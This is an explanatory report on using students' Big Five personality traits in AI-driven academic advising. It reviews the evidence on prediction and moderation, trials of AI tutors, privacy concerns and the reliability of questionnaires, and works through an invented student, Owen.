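# Using students' personality traits in AI-driven advising: consent, privacy and the risks of tailoring

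## What trait-based advising is

Academic advising is the help colleges and universities give students in planning their studies. Advisers, who may be full-time professionals or teaching staff, talk with students about courses, degree choices and the rules on credits and deadlines. NACADA's *Concept of Academic Advising* (2006), a statement by the advisers' association, broadens advising to include life and career goals, campus resources and the habit of making good decisions. Under the statement, advisers should also acknowledge each student's "individual characteristics, values, and motivations", which good advisers have presumably always done by getting to know their students.

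In trait-based advising, software does part of the advising and adapts the content, timing or wording of its support to a student's personality traits, which it takes from a questionnaire or infers from behaviour. Two students with identical transcripts might therefore get different advice, such as a lighter timetable for one and an earlier reminder for the other. Hardly anyone has built and tested such a system, although AI advising that doesn't use personality traits already exists in many forms.

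### What AI advising tools do now

Human advising reaches fewer students than colleges would like. Fewer than half of students know that academic advising is available and 29% use it, according to Tyton Partners' *Career Readiness and Financial Pressures at the Forefront of Student Support* (2025), a survey of more than 3,000 students, advisers, teachers and administrators at over 825 American institutions. Staff shortages are pushing more than 70% of large and public institutions to raise the number of students per adviser. Only 10% of frontline staff in the survey used generative AI for their work, and 3% used the AI features in their advising software. By contrast, Prothero (2026), in *Teens Are Using AI to Research Colleges. Is That a Good Thing?*, reports a survey of more than 5,000 American high-school students in which about half used AI to help pick a college, and it affected what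 they went on to study.

The most common AI advising tools answer questions about rules. They search the institution's own documents and use a language model to write a reply from the results, because a general-purpose model tends to invent local policy. *AdvisorX* (Jiang, Haroon and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot of this kind. It stores academic details from the student's messages in a profile, looks up policies and courses, asks for missing facts and drafts a reply, which an adviser edits or approves before the student sees it. Eight advisers at a private American university tried it on four prepared questions. Five rated its usefulness 4 out of 5 and three were neutral. For a question from a student at risk of failing a course, most advisers judged the draft accurate but still wanted to answer the student themselves.

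Other tools plan degrees. *Aurora* (2026) pairs a language model with explicit rules about prerequisites, so that the student is allowed to follow the plan it proposes. *A Hybrid AI Framework for Academic Advising* (2026) combines grade predictions with a rule-based system.

Choosing a major, the main subject of an American degree, is harder to reduce to rules. Lekan and Pardos (2025), in *AI-Augmented Advising*, surveyed 33 undeclared first- and second-year students at the University of California, Berkeley, about their favourite and least favourite courses, interests and career ideas. They gave the answers and a list of 111 majors to the June 2023 version of GPT-4, and showed its recommendations to 25 advisers. The advisers rated the recommendations 4.0 out of 5 for helpfulness, but GPT-4 picked the same major as the adviser for only 33% of students. That figure is hard to interpret because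 only one adviser saw each student's case, so the study could not measure how often two advisers would agree. Many of the mismatched majors were also in the same subject area. The model is now several generations old, though the advisers' complaints may be less dated. Nine responses called the advice reductive or lacking in nuance, and nine wanted the system to ask more questions and tell students less.

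Adding personal details to an AI's prompt can change its advice without bringing it closer to what human advisers recommend. When Lekan and Pardos added details such as gender and ethnicity, the recommendation changed for ten of the 33 students, but overall agreement with advisers stayed at 33%. One African-American woman's recommendation changed from history to African American studies, while her adviser had suggested political science.

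Colleges also use advising systems to make forecasts and send reminders. Lekan and Pardos describe an early example, Purdue University's Course Signals, which showed students a red, yellow or green light according to how they were doing in a course. Marist College predicted which students would drop out of a course and directed them to help. Newer workload analytics use enrolment records and data from the online course platform to estimate how much time and mental effort a set of courses will take and how much stress it will cause.

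Nearly all AI advising software personalises advice using students' records, interests and goals. BYU-Idaho's *Using AI to Make Academic Advising More Personal* (2026) describes an adviser who works this way. She asks permission at the start of a meeting, shares her screen and types in what the student says about hobbies and career plans, then asks what the tool got wrong. The student supplies all the information the tool has about them and can correct it on the spot, which is a good standard for trait profiles.

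### The terms

A trait is a fairly stable tendency that differs between people. Some students keep a calendar, start early and hand work in on time, and they did much the same last year. A state changes with the situation, so one of those students may be frantic in a week with three exams and relaxed the following Monday. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* cites estimates that differences between people account for only 18% to 33% of the variation in momentary personality states. The rest comes from the same person behaving differently from one moment to the next. A trait score is therefore a long-run average and a poor guide to how a student feels on a particular day.

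"Fairly stable" also needs qualifying. Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, pooled eight long-running surveys covering 166,971 people in four countries. Average personality levels changed over life about as much as life satisfaction, income and self-esteem did, and often more. These averages span decades, so they don't show how much one student changes in a term. But a college that measures a student at eighteen and still uses the score at twenty-two is assuming more stability than the evidence supports.

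Psychologists usually describe personality with five broad traits, known as the Big Five. Openness is curiosity and inventiveness, which might lead an economics student to take a course on Byzantine art. Conscientiousness is organisation and diligence. An extraverted student may start a study group, and an agreeable one may share notes with someone who missed the lecture. Neuroticism is a tendency towards worry and low mood, which might keep a student awake over a minor quiz. Each trait is a scale, and most people are near the middle.

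A behavioural proxy is a pattern in recorded behaviour that stands in for a measured trait, such as repeatedly enrolling late, which a system might treat as a sign of procrastination. A nudge is a prompt or default that steers a choice without removing any options, such as an email suggesting that a student draft a timetable two weeks before registration opens.

The term that carries most of the argument is moderator, a characteristic that changes how strongly something else affects an outcome. Suppose a college sends some students a planning reminder and compares their grades with everyone else's. In its simplest form the statistical model is:

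grade = b₀ + b₁ × reminder + b₂ × trait + b₃ × (reminder × trait) + error

Here b₂ measures how much better students with a high trait score do without the reminder, which is the trait's role as a predictor. The effect of the reminder on a given student is b₁ + b₃ × trait, so b₃ measures moderation. In an invented example, the reminder might add 0.10 of a grade point for a student of average conscientiousness, and b₃ might be −0.08 for each standard deviation, the usual unit of spread within a group. A student one standard deviation below average would then gain 0.18, and a student one above would gain 0.02. If b₃ were zero, all students would gain the same amount, and the trait would give no reason to treat them differently, except perhaps to decide who gets help first when it is scarce.

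### The proposal for trait-aware learning analytics

Learning analytics is the collection and analysis of data about students in order to understand and improve their learning. Borchers, Deininger and Pardos (2026), in *Toward Trait-Aware Learning Analytics*, a position paper for the field's main conference in Bergen in April 2026, argue that the field adapts almost entirely to states: what a student knows at the moment, whether she is engaged, which error she just made. Where researchers have measured personality, they have mostly used it afterwards to explain results, without changing anything the system did. (Pardos is also a co-author of the GPT-4 study and of the workload analytics.)

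The proposal uses traits in two ways: as moderators, which show for whom a given kind of support works, and as building blocks of design, which help set when the system gives support, how it words it and how much it gives. For example, the system might offer support when a heavy workload coincides with signs of procrastination. Its feedback could stress the process of learning for one student and results for another.

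The proposed use of personality traits goes beyond predicting grades. Neuroticism, for example, has a reported link with academic performance of only −0.02, so it would add almost nothing to a model that forecasts grades, but it could still guide how advice is presented. A student prone to worry might see the same workload forecast as everyone else, but with recovery periods and manageable milestones in place of urgent deadline warnings.

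As a research programme the proposal runs in four steps:

1. Choose a small set of traits that theory links to the problem, and write down in advance who should benefit more. The paper's example is that smoothing out workload should help students low in conscientiousness most.
2. Measure the traits with an established questionnaire. Where that is impractical, use a behavioural proxy, after checking it against questionnaire answers from a smaller group.
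3. Test the interaction, the b₃ term above, in an analysis registered beforehand, with allowances for differences between students, courses and terms.
4. Build the adaptation, try it in an experiment on new students, and report results for each trait group and each demographic group as well as on average.

Borchers and colleagues attach three conditions to trait-based advising: students opt in, the college collects only the data its stated purpose needs, and nobody uses a trait score to keep a student out of a course or programme. They don't address how a college should share out scarce advising time, which they consider a value judgement for the institution. This is a large omission, because a college short of advisers will be tempted to use trait scores to decide who gets that time.

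### The case against advice for the average student

The best argument for the programme is that a college does not necessarily avoid harm by giving every student the same advice. Advisers often discourage all students from taking an overload of courses, which needlessly delays the degrees of any who would do well under a heavy load. Similarly, a reminder that helps the typical student may only alarm an anxious one, and average results would not reveal that harm. Borchers and colleagues conclude that too little personalisation can matter as much ethically as too much.

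They support this with an analysis of 507 German seventh-graders who practised English on a tutoring program, covering about 222,000 recorded actions. Among pupils with little prior knowledge and moderate motivation, correcting mistakes after feedback was associated with better scores on the final test. Among pupils who knew equally little but were less motivated, it was associated with worse scores. A program that interpreted corrections the same way for every pupil would have misjudged one of these groups.

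This is good evidence that averages mislead, but rather weak evidence for personality-based advising. The groups differed in motivation and prior knowledge, which are easier to change than the Big Five and less awkward to ask about. The pupils were about twelve, and the result is a correlation. An adviser can also avoid relying on averages by asking how many hours a student works and looking at last term's grades. The case for using trait scores depends on their adding something useful once a college knows those things, and only trials can show whether they do.

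### Whose personality?

Searches for "personality" and "advising chatbot" mostly turn up studies of the personality that designers give the chatbot, not the student's personality. In *Interacting with a Chatbot-Based Advising System*, Kuhail, Thomas and colleagues (2022) wrote three versions of an advising bot, one agreeable, one conscientious and one extraverted, had psychologists vet them and tested them with 43 students. The bot did not adapt to the student, but its personality affected how authentic it seemed and how much students intended to engage with it.

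A later experiment comes closer to testing trait-based advising. In *Assessing the impact of emojis in personality-imbued chatbots*, Kuhail, AL-Shamaileh and colleagues (2025) had 153 students use a conscientious and an extraverted bot, each with and without emojis, and recorded whether conscientiousness or extraversion was the student's own dominant trait. Emojis lowered students' intention to use the bots, and the student's personality influenced how they judged each one. A match between bot and student might therefore affect whether students like the tool. But liking a chatbot doesn't mean choosing better courses, so a vendor can't cite such results as proof that trait-based advising works.

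### How common it is

Personality has long played a part in guidance. Career questionnaires are widespread, and platforms such as Naviance, which American high schools use for college planning, routinely give them to students. A student fills one in, reads a list of suggested occupations and may discuss it with a counsellor.

Tested systems that change their advice according to a trait score seem to be rare. Andalusia, Suakanto and Parameswari (2026), in *Developing a Personality-Aware Agentic AI Framework for Academic and Career Recommendation*, identified 21 relevant studies from 199 records. Most of these used personality to explain grades or career preferences, and only a few used it as an input for recommendations. The review searched a single database, so it may have missed some relevant studies. The paper also proposes a system, which nobody has yet tested. Borchers and colleagues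 found no study in learning analytics that chose its trait measures in advance, adapted support to them and then tested the result.

### An invented student

Owen is a second-year biology student who works evening shifts at a supermarket. He wants to take five courses next term, including organic chemistry and statistics, so that he can graduate on time. On a Big Five questionnaire he scores below average on both conscientiousness and neuroticism. In person he is good company, easygoing and a bit disorganised.

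Owen's low neuroticism is probably good for his peace of mind, but worry gets some disorganised students to study, and he has little of it. His combination of traits is also the only one for which a workload study by Borchers and Pardos did not find the usual link between heavier terms and better grades. A tool that works from records would check his prerequisites, estimate the hours and approve the plan. A trait-based tool might suggest four courses instead of five, or keep the five and offer a week-by-week schedule. It can do either only if the college has first asked Owen about his personality, and the college needs a good reason to ask.

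## Deciding whether a trait is worth collecting

A college that wants to ask Owen about his personality has four questions to answer first:

1. Does the trait predict the outcome the college cares about, such as grades?
2. Does the trait change what works, so that the same advice helps one student more than another?
3. Would the score change the advice, once the adviser knows the student's grades, working hours and goals?
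4. Do students who get trait-based advice end up better off than students who get good advice without it?

A questionnaire and a file of grades can show in an afternoon whether a trait predicts students' grades, but finding out whether using it in advising benefits them takes a randomised trial and at least a term of waiting. The trial is still needed because a trait can predict grades without being useful for advising. A student's home address, for example, may predict her grades quite well but not help an adviser decide which courses she should take.

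### Predicting grades

Conscientiousness is worth collecting because it correlates more strongly with grades than the other Big Five traits do. *Big Five Personality Traits and Academic Performance* (Mammadov, 2022) pooled 267 samples with 413,074 people and found a correlation of 0.27 between conscientiousness and grades, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.16 for openness, 0.09 for agreeableness, 0.01 for extraversion and −0.02 for neuroticism.

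A correlation of 0.27 between conscientiousness and grades is solid by the standards of personality research but modest for advising an individual student. Conscientiousness accounts for about 7% of the variation in grades (0.27 squared). If two students are picked at random, the more conscientious one will have the better grades about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Borchers and colleagues' table of traits lists larger figures for conscientiousness, 0.56 and 0.54, without naming a unit. The entries can't all be correlations, because the table also gives 1.17 for self-efficacy (a student's belief that she can succeed), and a correlation can't exceed 1. A correlation of 0.27 becomes 0.56 when converted into a standardised difference between two groups, so the table probably mixes two scales. Comparing its entries directly would make conscientiousness look three and a half times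 as important as openness, but the ratio of their correlations is under two.

*Big Five personality predictors of post secondary academic performance*, a 2007 meta-analysis, found conscientiousness to be the strongest predictor too, with mixed evidence for openness and extraversion. It also found that the narrower traits within each of the Big Five generally predict grades better than the five broad ones. A college that only wants to know whether students plan their work therefore has little reason to give them a full personality questionnaire, which includes items on worry and sadness.

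Reverse causation is a worry, since a student with good grades may describe herself as organised because of them. Corazzini, D'Arrigo and colleagues, in *The influence of personality traits on university performance*, avoided this problem by using ten-item questionnaires that 3,242 new students at the University of Messina filled in when they enrolled in 2016, before they had sat any exams. Conscientiousness and openness still predicted first-year averages after controlling for schooling and the parents' education and jobs. In Meier-Faust, Schulze and colleagues (2025), *Personality in the Classroom*, parents rated the personalities of 3,043 German seventh-graders, and the same two traits predicted school grades two years later, even after controlling for earlier performance.

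Neuroticism is the most sensitive of the Big Five traits to hold data on, because questionnaires measure it by asking about anxiety and low mood, which is close to asking about mental health. Yet on average it predicts almost nothing about university grades. Corazzini and colleagues list earlier studies, and most of the samples show no link between grades and emotional stability, the opposite end of the same scale. Three show a positive link and three a negative one. Borchers and colleagues meant to leave out traits with null or inconsistent links to achievement, but kept neuroticism.

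A trait can have almost no average association with grades because two effects cancel. *Influence of personality and emotional competences on academic performance*, a study of 537 French undergraduates, linked neuroticism to better grades directly and to worse grades through stress. This is plausible, since worry makes some students revise and keeps others awake. A trait that does not predict grades can therefore still be a moderator, meaning that it changes how strongly something else affects them.

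### Changing what works

For course loads, the moderation model has the same form as it had for reminders, with workload in place of the reminder. With workload and conscientiousness both measured in standard deviations from the average, it is:

grade = b₀ + b₁ × workload + b₂ × conscientiousness + b₃ × (workload × conscientiousness) + error

The link between workload and grades for a given student is b₁ + b₃ × conscientiousness. Suppose b₁ is 0.08 and b₃ is 0.03. A term one standard deviation heavier then goes with a grade 0.11 points higher for a student one standard deviation above average in conscientiousness, and 0.05 points higher for a student one standard deviation below. With enough data, this interaction would be statistically significant, but both students have the same reason to take the heavier term. The link turns negative only for students more than 2.67 standard deviations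 below average, about four in a thousand.

If b₁ is 0.02 and b₃ is 0.06 instead, the link turns negative a third of a standard deviation below average. About 37% of students are below that point, so the score could matter a great deal. A vendor who reports only that an interaction was significant has therefore left out the useful part, which is where on the scale the best advice changes and how many students are on each side.

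#### The workload study

The evidence closest to advising comes from Borchers and Pardos (2025), in *Performance Under High Course Workload*, a manuscript that Borchers and colleagues summarise and list as submitted for publication. The study combined three kinds of data:

- Enrolment records, with workload analytics for each course.
- Short questionnaires on conscientiousness, neuroticism and academic self-efficacy, from students who had opted in.
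- Term grades, put on a common scale.

Borchers and Pardos registered their statistical model in advance. The model had a separate baseline for each student and tested whether the traits changed the link between workload and grades.

On the whole, students got better grades in heavier terms. The exception was students who scored comparatively low on both conscientiousness and neuroticism. Being disorganised didn't remove the link, and neither did being calm, but the combination did. This is a three-way interaction, and the full model has a term for workload × conscientiousness × neuroticism along with all the simpler ones. With invented coefficients, the link between workload and grades might be:

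0.075 + 0.025 × C + 0.025 × N − 0.025 × (C × N)

where C is conscientiousness and N is neuroticism. Students one standard deviation above or below average would then look like this:

| Conscientiousness | Neuroticism | Grade points per standard deviation of extra workload |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | +0.10 |
| High | Low | +0.10 |
| Low | High | +0.10 |
| Low | Low | 0.00 |

The summary omits the real coefficients and the number of students, so nobody can say whether the difference is large enough to act on. The affected group may also be small. If "low" means the bottom third of each scale and the two scales were unrelated, one student in nine would be in the group. The true share is probably lower, because disorganised people tend to worry more than organised ones.

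Borchers and colleagues infer that students like Owen tend to benefit from a conservative course load with added structure. That is a reasonable guess, but it doesn't follow from the result.

Students in the study chose their own course loads. Those higher in self-efficacy chose heavier terms and also got better grades, so some of the link between workload and grades probably reflects who signs up for heavy terms. Giving each student a separate baseline doesn't fully solve this, because the model still relies partly on differences between students. Comparing each student only with their own other terms would be stricter, but it can still mislead. For example, Owen might take five courses in the one term when the supermarket cuts his shifts, and do well because he has more time.

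If "no link" means that Owen would get about the same grades with five courses as with four, that is an argument for taking five, since he would graduate sooner. Only a negative link would count against the heavier load, and only if the load itself were causing the lower grades. The summary reports that the benefit of heavier terms was absent in his group, but gives no figure for how far the link fell.

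A college could test this with an experiment. It could take students who had asked for a heavy term, randomly pick half of them for encouragement to drop a course, and compare grades, credits and time to graduation with and without the encouragement in each trait group. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 0.10 standard deviations, a trial that splits students evenly needs about 3,100 of them. To detect a difference of 0.10 between the effect on the more conscientious half and the effect on the less conscientious half, it needs about 12,500, because each effect is estimated from only half the students and the difference between two estimates is noisier than either one. Errors in the questionnaire would increase the number further.

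### Changing the advice

Even if a trial showed that students low in both traits do better with four courses, the score would be worth collecting only if it led the adviser to give different advice. Owen wants to take five courses while working evenings. Under the US federal definition, one credit means an hour of class and two hours of study a week, so five three-credit courses take 45 hours. If he works 20 hours, his week comes to 65 hours, not counting meals or travel. Any competent adviser would suggest a four-course limit or a summer course without knowing that he is easygoing.

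Pardos, Borchers and Yu (2023), in *Credit hours is not enough*, used 596 course ratings from 127 Berkeley students and found that credits explained little of how heavy a course felt. The number of assignments and the share of students who dropped the course late in the term explained more. Adding facts about the individual student, such as grades and completed prerequisites, improved the explanation only a little. An adviser who wants to predict how hard a term will be might therefore do better to study the courses than the student.

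Giving students that forecast can change what they choose, even without trait data. *Course Load Analytics Interventions on Higher Education Course Selection* (Borchers and Pardos, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in which 61 undergraduates chose between pairs of courses that met the same requirement. Some saw an ordinary catalogue, and their choices had no clear relation to credits. Others also saw estimates of time, mental effort and stress, and they leaned towards courses with less work per credit. Mental effort influenced their choices most. The effect was the same for first-years and older students. The choices were hypothetical, so the experiment can't show whether these students would have learned more or got better grades.

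#### What a college can use first

Past grades are the obvious alternative to a trait score, because the college already has them. *Psychological Correlates of University Students' Academic Performance* (Richardson, Abraham and Bond, 2012) pooled 241 data sets on factors associated with university grades. Conscientiousness had a correlation of 0.19 with those grades, compared with 0.40 for school grades, 0.35 for the grade the student was aiming for, and 0.59 for performance self-efficacy, the student's expectation of how well she would do. An adviser can get the last two by asking, "What are you hoping for in this course, and do you think you'll get it?"

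The value of collecting a trait depends on how much it adds to the information already held. School grades that correlate at 0.40 with university grades account for 16% of the variation in them. If conscientiousness and school grades correlate at 0.2 (an assumption, but not an extreme one), adding conscientiousness raises that to a little over 17%. Being organised helps students earn their school grades, so those grades already partly reflect the trait.

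Advisers may also be able to see the behaviour behind the trait directly. Theobald, Bellhaeuser and Imhof (2018) used platform logs to follow 424 university students through an online class. Conscientious students got better exam grades because they spread their studying over the term. The logs recorded when students studied, so a tutor could see that a student had not opened anything since week two and write to him about it without assessing his personality.

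Often the best substitute for a trait score is to ask students what they prefer. A college deciding whether to send Owen one reminder or three can ask him how many he would like. He may be wrong about what helps him, as people often are, but a personality score is only an indirect guess at the same thing. Some adaptations don't require sorting students by personality. Manageable milestones and recovery weeks, which Borchers and colleagues suggest for worriers, would probably not hurt anyone else.

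The case for collecting a trait is stronger for new students. A first-year has no college grades, a mature student's school record may be twenty years old, and someone from a weak school may be far more capable than her transcript suggests. A measure of conscientiousness might add information missing from the rest of these students' files. The college would still have to show that this information changes the advice. A simple way to check is to take a hundred old cases of this kind from a research study whose participants agreed to give trait scores, have advisers write recommendations without the scores, then reveal the scores and count how many recommendations change.

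A trait may change a recommendation without improving it. At Berkeley, personal details shifted the majors GPT-4 suggested but didn't bring them closer to the advisers' choices. To find out whether a changed recommendation is better, someone has to check what happens to the students.

### Doing better

Education researchers have been trying to match teaching to types of student for more than half a century, in what they call aptitude-treatment interaction research. "Aptitude" covers any characteristic of the learner, and "treatment" means the way of teaching. *Aptitudes and Instructional Methods* (Cronbach and Snow, 1977) reviewed the early decades and found no interaction secure enough to guide teaching directly. The most dependable pattern was that weaker students gain more from tightly structured lessons, while stronger students do as well or better with more freedom. That pattern depends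 on what a student already knows and can do, which a teacher can find out with a short test.

Learning styles are the best-known failure. The idea was that some people learn better from pictures and others from words, so teachers should match their lessons to each student's style. *Learning Styles* (Pashler, McDaniel and colleagues, 2008) set out the evidence that would support this. Researchers would have to classify students by style, randomly assign students of each style to different methods, give everyone the same test, and find that the best method for one group was not the best for the other. If pictures worked best for both groups, everyone should get pictures. Very few studies had used this design, and several of those contradicted the theory. Students did have preferences and willingly reported them, but teachers couldn't use those preferences to decide how to teach.

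The Big Five have decades of validation behind them, whereas learning styles were a poor construct with poor questionnaires, so Big Five scores are more likely to mean something. But Cronbach and Snow's material included well-measured abilities, and the interactions between those abilities and teaching methods were also hard to pin down. Good measurement makes it worth testing whether tailoring advice to the Big Five helps students, but doesn't show that tailoring works.

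Prompts that help in small studies may help much less at scale. In *Scaling Up Behavioral Science Interventions in Online Education*, Kizilcec, Reich and colleagues (2020) tested short prompts on about a quarter of a million students in 247 online courses from Harvard, MIT and Stanford. Average effects were around a tenth of those in earlier, smaller studies. One type asked students to plan when and how they would study, the kind of prompt a trait-based system might send to a disorganised student. It raised activity for the first few weeks but had no effect on how many finished. Another type, which asked students to write about how the course connected with their values, helped students in poorer countries, but only in courses where they otherwise finished less often than other students.

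The study also tested whether machine learning could identify which prompt to give each person, and found minimal evidence that it could. This weakens the case for personalised nudges in general. It doesn't quite rule out tailoring by personality, because the study did not test Big Five matching, but the sample was larger than any college could assemble and the gains from individual targeting still didn't appear.

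#### Trials with AI tutors

Recent studies of AI tutors have tested personality more directly, though most measured outcomes other than learning. *Investigating Learner-Aware Design of LLM-Generated Educational Feedback* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative experiment, in which 321 Japanese high-school students answered biology questions and received feedback that GPT-5 wrote in six styles, assigned at random. The plain version said whether the answer was right and explained the gap in the student's reasoning. The others added features such as highlighted key terms, concrete steps to take, or praise and encouragement.

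The plain feedback worked best. After a wrong answer, 64% of students who received it were right on the next try, compared with 47% for the least effective style. The encouraging style did significantly worse than the plain one, and more than half of its messages contained no concrete advice on what to revise. Praise seems to have replaced advice, which should worry anyone planning to send anxious students gentler feedback. Furuhashi and colleagues compared personality groups only on how students rated the feedback. They found some differences in the pattern of ratings, mainly for new information and emotional tone, but don't claim that these are reliable. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether anxious students learned more from the encouraging version.

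Rooein, Pal Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *PATS*, built a tutor that adapts to a pupil's Big Five personality traits. One part of the system picks a trait to act on, chooses from a list of teaching strategies for that trait and writes a plan, and another part writes the reply. The tutor tells a worried pupil that mistakes are normal, and gives a disorganised one small steps and frequent quizzes. Teachers consistently preferred its conversations to those of two simpler tutors, one of which had also been told the pupil's personality.

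The pupils, however, were language models playing children with exactly the personalities the tutor had on file. Such a test can show that the tutor behaves as designed and that teachers like the design, but not that real children learn more. The system's recommendations would also conflict for Owen. Its list recommends step-by-step support for low conscientiousness, but letting the student try alone first for low neuroticism. The system handles this by acting on one trait at a time, while the only workload finding that applies to him depends on having both traits together.

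Smaller studies add little evidence. Zhuo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Deserves a Teacher They Like*, had 15 undergraduates rate virtual-reality teachers with different personalities and trained a model to predict which teacher each would prefer. They measured self-reported experience but did not test knowledge. *User-Chatbot Similarity in Communication Style and Avatar Appearance for Enhanced Learning* (2025) describes an experiment in which 88 university students used a chatbot that did or didn't match their writing style and appearance. Matching had no significant effect, but the experiment was probably too small to detect any but a fairly large one.

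The best evidence in favour of matching comes from outside education. In *Personality Pairing Improves Human-AI Collaboration*, Ju and Aral (2025) randomly paired 1,258 people with AI agents prompted to show high or low levels of each Big Five trait. The pairs made 7,266 display advertisements for a real think tank. Independent raters judged the ads, which received almost five million views in a field test on the social network X. The personalities of both human and AI affected the quality of the work, and some combinations did better than others. The trial was large and preregistered, its outcome came from people outside the experiment, and education has nothing like it on personality. But making an advertisement takes an hour or so, whereas choosing courses shapes a degree. The trial also varied the AI's manner, not the content of any advice. Ju and Aral have a commercial interest too.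 According to MIT Sloan, they founded Pairium AI, a company that develops AI personalisation.

#### Trials of tailoring without traits

The successful trials of tailoring in education have adapted to what students know or are studying, not to their personality. Chung, Zhang and colleagues, in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, ran a five-month Python course in ten Taipei high schools. All students had the same AI tutor. Half got practice problems in a fixed order from easy to hard. For the other half, an algorithm chose the difficulty of each problem by estimating the student's current mastery from solution attempts and conversations with the tutor.

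Among the 770 students in the analysis, those with the adaptive order scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam taken without AI. Chung and colleagues equate this with as much as six to nine months of schooling, though Chung told The Hechinger Report that the conversion was "not a perfect estimate". The comparison is fair because the control group had an equally good tutor and lacked only the adaptation. Similarly, *The Tailoring Premium* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025) records a trial with 2,440 secondary students in which a chatbot fitted to the curriculum raised immediate learning by 0.126 standard deviations.

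These gains came from adapting to a student's progress or a school's syllabus, which change over time and are not sensitive. To justify collecting personality traits, a system would have to outperform that kind of tailoring, not just a generic chatbot. Few projects check for such gains. Borchers and Pardos cite a review in which only 11 of 689 studies of learning analytics in higher education measured whether an intervention improved academic outcomes.

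A college could run the missing trial at fairly low cost. It would ask volunteers for their trait scores, then have the system draft two sets of advice for each student, one based on grades, working hours, goals and course workloads, and the other on the same information plus the trait. The two drafts would probably agree for most students, whose results couldn't show whether the trait improves advice. The college would therefore randomly assign one of the two drafts only to students whose drafts differ, and compare the two groups' credits, grades and wellbeing a year later. If hardly any drafts differ, the college would know before starting the trial that the trait isn't worth collecting.

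### When to leave the trait out

A college should not collect a trait for routine advising if any of the following is true:

- Nobody can name the decision that the score would change and the point on the scale where it would change.
- The only evidence is that the trait predicts grades, or that it altered a link between workload and grades in observational data.
- Grades, paid work, goals or a direct question to the student would lead to the same advice in nearly every case.
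- The adapted support is harmless to other students and cheap enough to give to everyone.
- No randomised trial has found that adding the trait to otherwise good advice improves an outcome students care about.

None of the Big Five traits currently meets the standard for collection. Conscientiousness comes closest, and it deserves a trial with volunteers among first-years and returning students who have few academic records. Neuroticism would need stronger evidence than the other traits, because a leaked or misused score could hurt the student more. It doesn't help forecast grades, and no test on real students has yet supported using it to soften the wording of advice.

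## Measuring traits with a questionnaire

A college testing trait-based advising needs scores that are accurate for individual students, because each student acts on their own advice. Researchers can usually use rougher scores, since random errors mostly cancel out in averages over hundreds of people. Much of the evidence for personality questionnaires shows that they work for groups.

### How a questionnaire works

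The Big Five Inventory–2 (BFI-2) has 60 short statements, such as "tends to be lazy". People rate how well each one describes them, from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). Soto and John describe how they built it in *The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)*. They split each of the Big Five into three narrower traits, or facets. Conscientiousness, for example, consists of organisation, productiveness and responsibility. Then they tried out a larger pool of statements, kept the best four for each facet, and checked the result on 1,000 internet users and 470 students.

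Half the statements for each trait describe a high scorer and half describe a low scorer. This balance protects against yea-saying, the habit of agreeing with any statement. A student who ticks "agree a little" 60 times gets a 3 on every trait, the middle of the scale. Soto and John note that people differ more in yea-saying during adolescence, so the balance matters more in a high school than in a university.

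Scoring takes a few seconds. The 15-item version of the BFI-2 has three statements on conscientiousness, and UC San Diego publishes the scoring key. Suppose Owen agrees a little that he tends to be disorganised, that he has difficulty getting started on tasks, and that he is reliable. Each answer scores 4. Disorganisation and slow starts are signs of low conscientiousness, so the scorer subtracts those two answers from 6. The final scores are 2, 2 and 4, which average 2.67.

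Owen's average means little until the college compares it with other people's. If the comparison group averages 3.4 with a standard deviation of 0.9 (invented figures), Owen is 0.8 standard deviations below average. The result also depends on which group the college chooses. Owen would look worse next to Soto and John's students than next to their internet users, because the students described themselves as more organised.

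His score is also sensitive to small changes in his answers. If he had chosen "neutral" for disorganisation and for slow starts, he would have scored 3.33, which is almost exactly average.

### Long and short forms

Reliability, which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than from error. Researchers usually estimate it with Cronbach's alpha or retest reliability. Cronbach's alpha needs only one sitting and is high when people answer the statements about a trait consistently. Retest reliability is the correlation between the same people's scores from two sittings. For conscientiousness on the full BFI-2, Soto and John found an alpha of 0.86 to 0.88, and a retest correlation of 0.83 among 110 students who took it again eight weeks later.

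Shorter questionnaires are less reliable, and a standard formula predicts by how much. If a scale has reliability r and someone changes its length by a factor of k, then:

new reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

*The Big Five Inventory–2* (Denissen, Geenen and colleagues, 2020) reports the measured alpha for all three lengths of the Dutch version. The table compares its figures for conscientiousness with the formula's predictions. The last row gives the average for published versions of the Ten-Item Personality Inventory, a popular questionnaire.

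| Form | Statements in all | Statements on conscientiousness | Alpha | Alpha predicted from length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full BFI-2 | 60 | 12 | 0.87 | – |
| Short form | 30 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Extra-short form | 15 | 3 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Ten-item scale | 10 | 2 | 0.56 | 0.53 |

The short forms lose about as much reliability as their length predicts, so better wording is unlikely to win much of it back.

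Many researchers accept short scales. *Short Forms Do Not Fall Short* compared 10-, 15- and 30-item forms in a large sample representative of German adults and found them adequate for research. *Are small measures big problems?*, a meta-analysis of business research, found that brief scales had about the same internal consistency as long ones, though several of their links with outcomes differed from those of long scales. Rammstedt, Roemer and Lechner (2023) are more cautious about the BFI-10, the ten-item scale that large social surveys use most, because recent studies found that its items don't group cleanly into five traits. On the questionnaire's Colby College web page, *The Big Five Inventory–2 (BFI-2)*, Soto and John recommend the full form for most studies. They allow personal and research use, so a college that wanted to use it for routine advising should ask them first.

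Alpha somewhat understates the reliability of short scales. A two-item scale with one question about tidiness and another about persistence will have a low alpha even if people give the same answers every time they take it. Henry, Thielmann and colleagues (2022), in *Test-retest reliability of the HEXACO-100*, had 416 people take a 100-item personality questionnaire twice, about 13 days apart. On narrow scales with higher retest reliability, people's self-ratings tended to agree more with ratings by people who knew them. Alpha was not linked to this agreement in the same sample. For the original ten-item scale, retest reliability is also higher than alpha, at about 0.76 for conscientiousness.

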